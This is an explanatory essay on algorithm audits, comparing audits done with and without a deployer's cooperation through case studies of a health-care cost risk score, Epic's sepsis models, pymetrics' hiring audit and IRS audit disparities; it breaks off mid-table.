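# Algorithm audits with and without the deployer's cooperation: what each finds and what each misses

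## What an audit is and what an auditor may be allowed to see

An algorithm audit is an evaluation of an algorithmic system meant to hold someone to account for it. The system might rank job applicants, score patients for their risk of falling ill, pick the next video on a website or answer questions as a chatbot. Journalists, academics, regulators, consultants and the companies themselves all carry out audits. Some auditors work with the organisation that runs the system and use its own files. Others test the system from outside without asking the organisation.

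The word "audit" has two earlier meanings. In a financial audit, a company opens its books to an accountant. In social science, an audit study is a field experiment on people who do not know they are in one. US government economists developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés, one under the name Emily and one under the name Lakisha, and compare the responses. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying this method to internet platforms. They point out that it works only if the subjects are unaware of it, whereas a financial auditor normally works with the company's knowledge.

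*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as the aim. To be independent, the auditor must be separate from the team that engineered the system, but may work for the same company. Other definitions are stricter. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) notes that by convention the exposés of journalists, academics and non-profits do not count as audits. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) follows *Outsider Oversight* and requires formal access to the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit of the most capable AI systems. A definition that requires access makes sense if the audit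 produces a certificate that strangers will rely on, but it is a poor one for anyone who wants to know what access adds, because it excludes audits done without it.

An audit can examine the developer, which built the system, the deployer, which uses it on people, or both. At online platforms and AI labs, these are usually the same company. Elsewhere they are often separate. A hospital may buy its risk score from a software firm, for example, and Brundage and colleagues observe that many companies only deploy or integrate AI systems that others have built.

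Auditors are usually sorted into first, second and third parties, but the definitions vary. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, defines first-party auditors as the company's own staff, second-party auditors as its contractors, and third-party auditors as those who have no contract with it. For Raji and colleagues, the second party is typically a customer checking that a supplier has kept to its contract, and the third party is an ostensibly independent body engaged to do the audit. The non-profit that Facebook engaged in 2018 to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar is therefore a second party under the survey's definitions and a third party under Raji and colleagues'. The term "external" also varies in meaning. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses it for auditors whom the organisation hires, while Birhane and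 colleagues use it for auditors who have no contract with the organisation.

People dispute these labels. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid academics to audit its candidate screening. They examined its code and tested it on deliberately biased data. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that when the company advertised the result as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter because pymetrics had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors.

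### Consent and depth

Much of the confusion comes from conflating whether the audited organisation agrees to the audit with how much the auditor gets to see. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), for example, equates adversarial audits with third-party audits and gives restricted access as their distinguishing feature. That is a fair description of most of them, but the word "adversarial" is more useful if it refers to consent alone. An adversarial audit is then one that outsiders carry out without the audited organisation's consent, and it need not involve hacking. In a cooperative audit, the deployer or developer willingly gives outsiders data, access or staff time, and audits of either kind can be deep or shallow.

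| | The auditor sees a lot | The auditor sees little |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation consents | A hospital shares its patients' risk scores and later illnesses | A company hands over statistics of its own choosing |
| The organisation does not consent | A court orders the release of internal records, or an employee leaks them | Researchers send queries or open test accounts |

A company can consent to an audit and still show the auditor very little. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, note that organisations mostly grant data access on their own terms, and warn that one could hand over poor data, take credit for cooperating and hide its disparities. Even when the auditor sees more, the public can learn little. HireVue, another seller of candidate screening, had a consultancy audit it through methods that included reviewing its documentation and interviewing people inside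 and outside the company. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?*, critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results and of putting the final report behind a non-disclosure agreement.

Without the deployer's consent, an auditor generally needs some form of compulsion, or a leak, to examine a system in depth. Sandvig and colleagues describe SABRE, the American Airlines reservation system that travel agents across the United States used to book flights by the mid-1970s. Employees had noticed that agents tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so the company adjusted the ranking to favour its own flights, including some that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Its president told Congress that this preferential display was why the company had built the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, required the operators of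 all such systems to disclose their criteria for ordering flights, the weight of each criterion and the programmers' specifications to anyone who asked.

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) describe a shallow, uninvited audit in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*. They audited Humantic AI and Crystal, two tools that predict job seekers' personalities, without working with either vendor. They only needed to be able to submit profiles and read the scores. Crystal frequently gave the same résumé different scores as a PDF and as raw text, which casts doubt on whether it measures personality.

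Consent also depends on whom the auditor asks. A hospital that bought a risk score can, if its contract allows, share its records of the scores and patient outcomes even if the firm that built the score refuses to show the model. The auditor can then measure how well the score works in that hospital, but may have to guess why it fails. Conversely, a developer may open its model to an auditor who never sees a customer's real cases.

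### Levels of access

The terms for an auditor's depth of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI as follows.

- Black-box access: the auditor designs inputs, sends them to the system and sees the outputs.
- Grey-box access: the auditor also gets some limited internal information. This might be the probabilities that a language model gives to possible next words, or some of its activations, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes on the way from input to output.
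- White-box access: the auditor has the whole model. That includes its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations and its gradients, which measure how the output would shift with small changes to the input or the weights. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further.
- Outside-the-box access: the auditor sees the material around the model, such as training data, source code, documentation, details of deployment and the results of internal tests.

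They add a variant of grey-box access called "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. They say this allows every model test that full white-box access does, with less risk of a leak.

Outside-the-box access is separate from these levels of access to the model, and on its own it does not allow any queries. An auditor may have documents but no access to the model, or the reverse. The divisions between the levels are also somewhat arbitrary. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access to the model as a scale that runs from the final output to the raw score behind it and then back through the network's layers one at a time. It counts the number of queries and the auditor's computing power as separate resources. Whether black-box access is enough remains in dispute.

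An auditor's access has at least two dimensions, the model and the cases it was used on, and these levels cover only the first. A hospital's files, for example, record the inputs, scores, decisions and outcomes of real cases. An auditor who holds them may be unable to send the system a new input, and so lack even black-box access, but can still check whether patients with low scores stayed well, which can't be learned from the model's weights. Records also differ in detail, and Zaccour and colleagues distinguish aggregate statistics, individual records that include the model's outputs, and individual records that leave them out.

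### Five designs for auditing a platform

Sandvig and colleagues set out five designs for auditing an internet platform, and much of the later literature borrows their terms.

In a code audit, the auditor obtains the algorithm's code and examines it. "Auditing Algorithms" questions whether this tells an auditor much, even if a platform agrees to it. Publishing the code helps spammers game it, and discrimination can rarely be traced to a particular line, because it may appear only when the code runs on particular data. Reddit made part of its ranking code public, and expert programmers still disagreed about what that part did.

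In a user survey, also called a noninvasive user audit, people report what the platform showed them or share their searches and results, which leaves the platform undisturbed. But memories are unreliable, and a sample with too few members of the disadvantaged group will miss the harm. Without an experiment, it is also difficult to tell what caused any difference found. Scraping, in which a program sends repeated requests and saves the responses, has the same problem with identifying causes. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used scraping to find that Netflix sorted films into 76,897 micro-genres.

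Test accounts, or "sock puppets", use the same method as the résumé experiment. Programs pose as users who differ in one chosen trait, so that a difference in treatment points to that trait as its cause. They can also take on traits that real people hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. But the method requires deception, since the auditor feeds false data into a live system and may break its terms of service or the law. Crowdsourcing replaces the programs with paid or volunteer humans. Sandvig and colleagues thought this the most promising design despite its cost, largely because US computer-crime law seemed less likely to apply to a person using a website than to a program doing the same thing.

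These are methods, and each is compatible with consent. The same paper imagines a well-behaved platform inviting test accounts in order to win trust.

### What the measures need

Imagine a hospital that gives each of 200 patients a high or low risk score and offers extra care to those who score high. The patients belong to two groups of 100. A year later the hospital checks who fell seriously ill.

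| | High score, fell ill | High score, stayed well | Low score, fell ill | Low score, stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Group B | 15 | 10 | 15 | 60 |

The parity gap is the difference between the system's average outputs for the two groups. Half of group A has a high score and a quarter of group B does, so the gap is 25 percentage points. It takes only the scores and the group labels to work this out. (They do need to be the scores of the people the system really meets. An auditor who invents patients gets the gap among invented patients.)

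Everything else requires ground truth, the real outcome to compare with each prediction. The false positive rate is the share of high scores among people who stayed well, which is 33% in group A (20 of 60) and 14% in group B (10 of 70). The false negative rate is the share of low scores among people who fell ill, which is 25% in group A (10 of 40) and 50% in group B (15 of 30). If the score decides who gets extra care, the gap in false negative rates matters most, because the hospital overlooks half of the group B patients who needed help.

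Calibration compares how often patients with the same score fall ill in each group. In both groups, 60% of patients with a high score fell ill (30 of 50 and 15 of 25), as did 20% of those with a low score. A score therefore indicates the same risk in both groups, so the tool treats them alike by this test.

Both findings are correct, and they conflict because the groups have different illness rates. Let *s* be the share of a group with a high score. If the score is calibrated at 60% and 20%, the group's overall illness rate is 0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*). Group A's rate is 40%, which makes *s* one half, and group B's is 30%, which makes it one quarter. These shares determine the error rates, which also differ between the groups. An audit's findings can therefore depend on the measure it uses. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the journalists who found racial disparities in COMPAS, a score for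 the risk of reoffending, compared error rates, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues used calibration to show bias in a health-care algorithm.

AUROC measures how well a system ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who fell ill has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stayed well, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 70 ill and 130 well patients make 9,100 pairs. The ill patient has the higher score in 4,500 of them and the two tie in 3,850, which gives (4,500 + 1,925) / 9,100, or about 0.71.

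Now suppose that 30 of the 75 low-scoring patients in group B had fallen ill, instead of 15. The scores and the 25-point parity gap are unchanged, but the false negative rate in group B rises from 50% to 67%, and a low score now means a 40% risk for group B and a 20% risk for group A. The tool is calibrated in the first case and badly miscalibrated in the second, but an auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell the two cases apart.

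An outside auditor can sometimes find the correct answers needed to test a system. To test facial recognition, for example, the auditor can collect photographs of people whose identities are already known. A prediction, such as whether a patient will become ill, cannot be checked until the outcome is known, so the auditor depends on whoever recorded the outcomes. Sometimes those records do not exist or would be impossible to collect. An employer does not find out how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job.

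## Audits run on hospital records

When a hospital gives researchers access to its records, they can compare a commercial algorithm's scores with what later happened to the patients, even if the company that built the algorithm does not know about the audit.

### A score that predicted spending

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a score that US hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals try to give them to the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

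The data came from a large academic hospital that used the score. The researchers had no contact with the developer until they had finished their analysis, and no confidentiality agreement limited what they could report. The audit therefore had only the deployer's cooperation.

They took all the primary care patients whom the hospital treated under risk-based contracts between 2013 and 2015. (Under such a contract, an insurer passes some of the financial risk of a patient's care to the hospital.) This gave them 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, many of whom appeared in more than one year. For each patient and year, they could see:

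- the score;
- the inputs to the score, which were the previous year's insurance claims, with the patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race;
- what the patient's care went on to cost;
- how ill the patient turned out to be, according to the diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs in the hospital's records.

They also knew which quantity the developer had trained the algorithm to predict, something that outside auditors usually have to guess.

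The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their doctors to consider enrolling them.

The main test checked calibration by comparing Black and White patients with the same score. This test requires choosing an outcome to compare, and in this case the result depended on that choice.

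The score failed when the researchers tested it against illness. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Because a count of conditions is a crude measure, the researchers also compared test results. Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more anaemia and higher cholesterol than White patients with the same score.

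The score passed when the test was cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients had costs of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

This happened because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict total medical spending. Its predictions were accurate for both groups, but the health system spends less on Black patients than on White patients who are equally ill. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

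Spending here is a proxy target, a quantity that a model predicts in place of the one that matters. Obermeyer and colleagues could not establish from their data why the spending differed. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. They suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, work and childcare, and that some doctors treat Black patients differently. They also cite a trial in which Black patients assigned a Black doctor took up more preventive care.

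To estimate how this affected places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real model could not be expected to achieve this, because the swaps use how ill patients turned out to be, which a model would have to predict.

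### Two patients with the same score

An invented example shows the mechanism. Tom, who is White, has four chronic conditions, and his care costs $2,500 a year for each. James, who is Black, has five, but his care costs $2,000 a year for each because he lives further from the clinic and misses more appointments. Each man's care costs $10,000 a year, so a model that predicts spending accurately gives them the same score, although James is sicker.

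Suppose the hospital offers help to everyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. Tom and James both qualify. But if James had four conditions, like Tom, the model would predict a cost of only $8,000. He needs five conditions to get the help that Tom gets with four.

An auditor who could only query the model would struggle to discover this. A test modeled on the résumé experiments would submit Tom's file twice and change only his race, but both copies would get the same score because the algorithm has no field for race.

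Comparing only the scores of real patients would have been misleading. In the hospital's data, the average Black patient's score was at the 52nd percentile and the average White patient's was at the 50th. Black patients made up 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cutoff. An auditor with only these figures might well have concluded that the score slightly favoured Black patients. Their share of the places was larger than their share of the population, but smaller than their share of the illness.

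A determined auditor could have done somewhat better by changing the costs in a file, leaving the diagnoses alone, and checking whether the score changed. The Society of Actuaries had already judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so the target wasn't much of a secret. Health researchers had also known for at least two decades that spending on Black patients is lower at the same level of need. An auditor could have suspected a bias from these facts, but would still have needed patients' scores alongside their health to confirm and measure it. The harm depends on how spending relates to illness among real patients, which no query to the model reveals.

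### Changing the target

Because the researchers had the inputs and outcomes, they could also test a remedy. They trained three new models on the hospital's data to predict three different targets, using the same method and again leaving out race. They then ran each model on patients who were not in the training data and examined the 3% it ranked highest.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
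|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on illness was somewhat worse than the model trained on cost at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and the group it ranked highest had nearly twice the proportion of Black patients.

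The hospital's records also allow a check on a defence the developer could raise, that doctors make the final decision. Doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, keeping the same enrolment rate at each score, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough to be chance. If it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score, 26.9% would have been Black.

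When the researchers later contacted the developer, it repeated their analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the developer tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then worked with the developer, unpaid, on a better predictor for a future version.

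The paper did not name the product, but New York's financial and health regulators identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division, in a letter to the company on 25 October 2019. *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (Government Technology, 2019) reported that the regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the researchers had found its cost model "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and the researchers attributed the bias to the model being designed to predict cost.

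The company also said that hospitals should use the score as only one of many pieces of information, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. An industry analyst told the same outlet that the study had looked at one medical centre. The analyst asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it, which is a reasonable question about any audit based on one deployer's records. The developer's replication largely resolves the question for the scores, but it cannot show how other hospitals used them.

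It is unclear whether hospitals still use the cost-based version of Impact Pro. In 2019 the new predictor was still only planned, and UnitedHealth was publicly defending the old one. Impact Pro was not unusual in predicting cost, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as the industry-wide approach, also adopted by non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies. For *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American asked eight of the largest US health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment.

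### Testing a vendor's claim about sepsis

Hospital records can also show whether a product works as well as its seller claims. The most thoroughly tested example is a warning system for sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but doctors find sepsis hard to recognise as it develops.

Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chooses the score at which staff get an alert. Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 in a document for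 its customers.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital, Michigan Medicine. The model's AUROC was 0.63. As Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the model raised alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, but these were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

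Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict another proxy target, when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although a warning would help most in the cases they overlook. Singh disagreed with Epic about what counted as sepsis and when it began, not about its calculations.

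Epic replied that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as it says customers must, and that the alert threshold was low. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cases. The threshold can't explain the AUROC, which doesn't depend on it. The company also denied that the model was secret, saying customers could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. If so, hospitals had much more than black-box access, but they still needed their own patients' outcomes to find out how well the model worked.

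*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the problem of timing more closely, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. Clinicians learn little from a high score that appears after they have placed such an order. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, changing only which scores they counted.

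| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The same model can therefore look good or useless on the same patients, depending on a decision that a reader of the headline figure might miss. To make the strictest comparison, an auditor needs to know when staff ordered each blood culture and antibiotic, which a table of scores and final diagnoses would not include.

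*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two public emergency departments in Houston, where the model did little better. The model gave an alert in the six hours before sepsis began in only 14.7% of cases. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the studies that reported an AUROC for the sepsis model. Across 922,754 encounters, the combined AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), well below Epic's range.

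The evidence is narrower than that number of encounters suggests. It comes from three studies, one of which covered nine hospitals in a single network and supplied 806,717 of the encounters. The other two are the Michigan studies, which cover overlapping dates at the same hospital and so almost certainly count some stays twice. Even so, the AUROC was below 0.76 at every site, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. In the nine-hospital network, the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

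Epic's deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient on a ward will die or need intensive care, did perform about as well as Epic reported. Patel and colleagues also pooled seven studies of the index and got an AUROC of 0.79, while Epic's own results average 0.80. The gap was larger for a score that predicts death within a year or so, with 0.76 in their analysis and 0.89 in Epic's.

### The second version

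In 2022, Epic released a new version of the sepsis model that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can retrain on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. It fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The new version does not seem to depend on doctors' suspicions as the old one did.

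The old version ran silently on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version beat it at every site. An AUROC of 0.84 is at the top of what Epic had claimed for the old version, so the claim was about right for at least one hospital but wrong for most of those that checked it.

A model with a high AUROC can still produce many false alarms when a condition is rare. Sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of the encounters. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new model flagged had sepsis. If each alert is counted separately, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every case that developed within the next 12 hours.

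Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the usual way of calculating AUROC overstates how well such models perform. They studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. The usual method takes one score for each patient. In this study, that was the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. This ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model less time to raise a false alarm.

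This method gave an AUROC of 0.86. When the researchers instead checked each hourly score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals mute repeated alerts to spare their staff. When the researchers simulated muting them for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alert silenced a later, more useful one.

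These hospitals used the model without tuning it, which may explain part of the difference. When Wong and colleagues assessed individual scores over a 12-hour window, they still got between 0.75 and 0.85. But the two teams calculated their figures differently, so it is hard to tell how much the tuning contributed.

Both versions remain in use. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the first Michigan study.

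### What the records leave out

Hospital records cover only people who reached the hospital. Everyone in the Impact Pro study had insurance and was a primary care patient. People with neither insurance nor a primary care provider may be the worst served, but they have no insurance claims from which to calculate a score, so an audit of the scores leaves them out.

The outcomes in the records also partly reflect unequal care. A chronic condition appears in a patient's file only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients see specialists less often, they probably have more undiagnosed illness, and the gap between 4.8 and 3.8 conditions would then understate the real difference. Laboratory results help, but only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests. The proposed remedy has the same weakness, because a model trained to predict recorded conditions will underestimate how sick people are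 when their conditions were never recorded.

The difficulty is worse for sepsis because the definition that Wong and colleagues used requires a clinician to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If clinicians miss a case entirely, the patient counts as not having sepsis, and a correct alert counts as a false alarm. The researchers checked the new model's performance by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no group that it served notably worse. This is only partly reassuring, because the check would not reveal whether doctors overlook sepsis more often in one group.

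A model in live use can also affect the records that auditors later use to judge it. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert looks correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think it was small in their study, because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new version. In the Boston study, the model ran without showing its scores to staff, which avoids the problem.

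One hospital's results may not hold at another. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the four health systems in the 2026 study needed alert thresholds ranging from 14 to 37, so a setting that suits one could produce far too many alerts at another or miss most of its cases. Each hospital needs its own audit, but many adopt such tools without one. Outsiders also can't easily recheck existing audits, because patient data are confidential and contracts often restrict who may share them. Obermeyer and colleagues published their code with an artificial dataset that imitates the real one.

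Finally, a hospital's files contain no explanation of the developer's choices. The Impact Pro researchers knew that the target was cost, but they could only suggest why the developer had picked it. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost is a convenient summary of a patient's needs, available in many datasets without any cleaning, and that may well be the reason. An auditor would need access to the company's internal documents and staff to find out whether anyone there considered another target, or compared Black and White patients before selling the score.

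## Audits run on the records of employers and public agencies

Tax authorities and city welfare offices often build or commission their own models, unlike hospitals that buy their risk scores. The agencies' files may therefore include the code, the training data and the reasons for choosing what each model predicts. Firms that sell hiring software hold similar material. Auditors have obtained such records both with and without permission.

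### A hiring firm that passed

Pymetrics paid for an audit of its system for screening job applicants, which used twelve short computer games adapted from psychological studies. An employer first had some of its best staff, typically 50 to 100 people, play the games. A model learned how their play differed from that of a comparison group, then scored applicants by how closely their play resembled that of the best staff.

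The company promised that every model it released would satisfy the four-fifths rule, a test in US hiring guidelines from 1978. Under this parity metric, the lowest pass rate of any group must be at least 80% of the highest. If half of the men pass, for example, at least 40% of the women must pass.

Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, checked whether the company kept its promise. The auditors, from Northeastern University, agreed on five questions with pymetrics in advance:

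- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly, for the two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups that US regulators define?
- Did the models use race or sex as an input?
- Could corrupted or deliberately biased training data slip past the test?
- Could a careless or dishonest employee release an unfair model?
- Did the company's way of preparing the data, such as filling in missing values, make the test misleading?

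Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and paid in full before it saw the findings. The auditors could publish unfavourable results, but first had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem. They put the contract online and did not tell pymetrics which tests they would run.

The auditors of pymetrics had far more than black-box access. They spent a day with the staff, read internal manuals and examined the code from seven finished client projects, one of which came with its data. They still had to trust that this material was genuine, since pymetrics chose the projects. At the end, an employee built and released a model in a live demonstration, which matched the code the auditors had read.

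pymetrics passed. The code applied the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex. The auditors also played the part of a dishonest client who supplies false data about its best employees, and could not produce a biased model that the code failed to flag. They did find that nothing in the software stopped an employee from skipping the test and releasing the model anyway. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors thought reasonable. An outsider with test accounts could not have learned any of this about the company's procedures.

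The audit did not address the more basic question of whether the games identify good employees. The auditors said that, as computer scientists, they were not qualified to judge this. Satisfying the four-fifths rule does not settle it, because a model that scored applicants at random would also satisfy the rule, given enough applicants. Data to check the games existed, since pymetrics tracked how its clients' recruits later performed. The company showed the auditors some validation results in confidence, and they urged it to publish them.

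They had also agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of groups, such as Black women. They did not check the company's yearly tests on real applicants either. More access would not have removed these limits, which came from the contract and the auditors' expertise. Rhea and colleagues, who had no help from the vendors of the two personality tests they studied, came closer to the question missing from this audit by asking whether the scores were stable enough to mean anything.

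Kun's *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountability done well, although he notes that the auditors reached their judgement without debating it with the company. His assessment seems fair if the standard is whether a company did what it said. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* is more sceptical. It examines early hiring audits and the incentives behind them, and concludes that auditing alone will not produce accountability. New York City has since made bias audits compulsory for many hiring tools.

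### Whom the tax authority audits

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, audits about one in 200 individual tax returns. It does not record taxpayers' race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024) that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The team was mostly academics but included an economist from the IRS and another from the Treasury. They had data on about 148 million returns for 2014 and some 780,000 tax audits. Accounting Today's *Study finds Black Americans more likely to face IRS tax audits* links the study to an executive order by President Biden telling federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity.

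The researchers first estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They used Bayes' rule, which here says that

P(Black | first name, surname, place) ∝ P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researchers repeat the calculation for non-Black taxpayers and scale the two numbers to add up to 1. This method assumes that, among people of the same race, names and neighbourhoods are unrelated. The researchers concede that this is probably false, but their estimates came close to the race that people in North Carolina reported when they registered to vote.

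Turning probabilities into a gap is harder. Suppose a town has two neighbourhoods of 1,000 taxpayers each, one 80% Black and the other 20% Black. The IRS audits 29 people in the mostly Black neighbourhood and 14 in the other. A researcher who cannot see anyone's race could estimate the gap in two ways:

- Weighted averages: each tax audit in the mostly Black neighbourhood counts as 0.8 of an audit of a Black taxpayer, and each one in the other neighbourhood as 0.2. This gives 26 audits per 1,000 Black taxpayers and 17 per 1,000 others, a gap of 0.9 percentage points.
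- A straight line: the audit rate rises by 1.5 points when the Black share rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line from 0% to 100% gives a gap of 2.5 points.

The weighted averages understate the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than their non-Black neighbours, because the method spreads each neighbourhood's audits evenly across its residents. The straight-line estimate overstates the gap if people of the same race face more audits in mostly Black neighbourhoods than elsewhere, perhaps because incomes there are lower. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers found that both held among the roughly 2.5 million taxpayers they could match to North Carolina's voter register.

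Nationally, weighted averages put the audit rate at 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The straight-line estimate of the gap was 1.34 points.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is larger for those with children. The IRS audits these claimants more than most taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But this explains only part of the gap, because the IRS also audited Black claimants at about three times the rate of other claimants.

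To find out why, the researchers needed to know what other ways of choosing returns would have caught. Ordinary tax audits cannot show this because they don't cover the returns the IRS left alone. But the IRS also audits a random sample of returns each year for research. Using nearly 72,000 of these, the researchers simulated different rules for choosing which claimants to audit, each selecting the same share as the IRS did.

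| Claimants chosen by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
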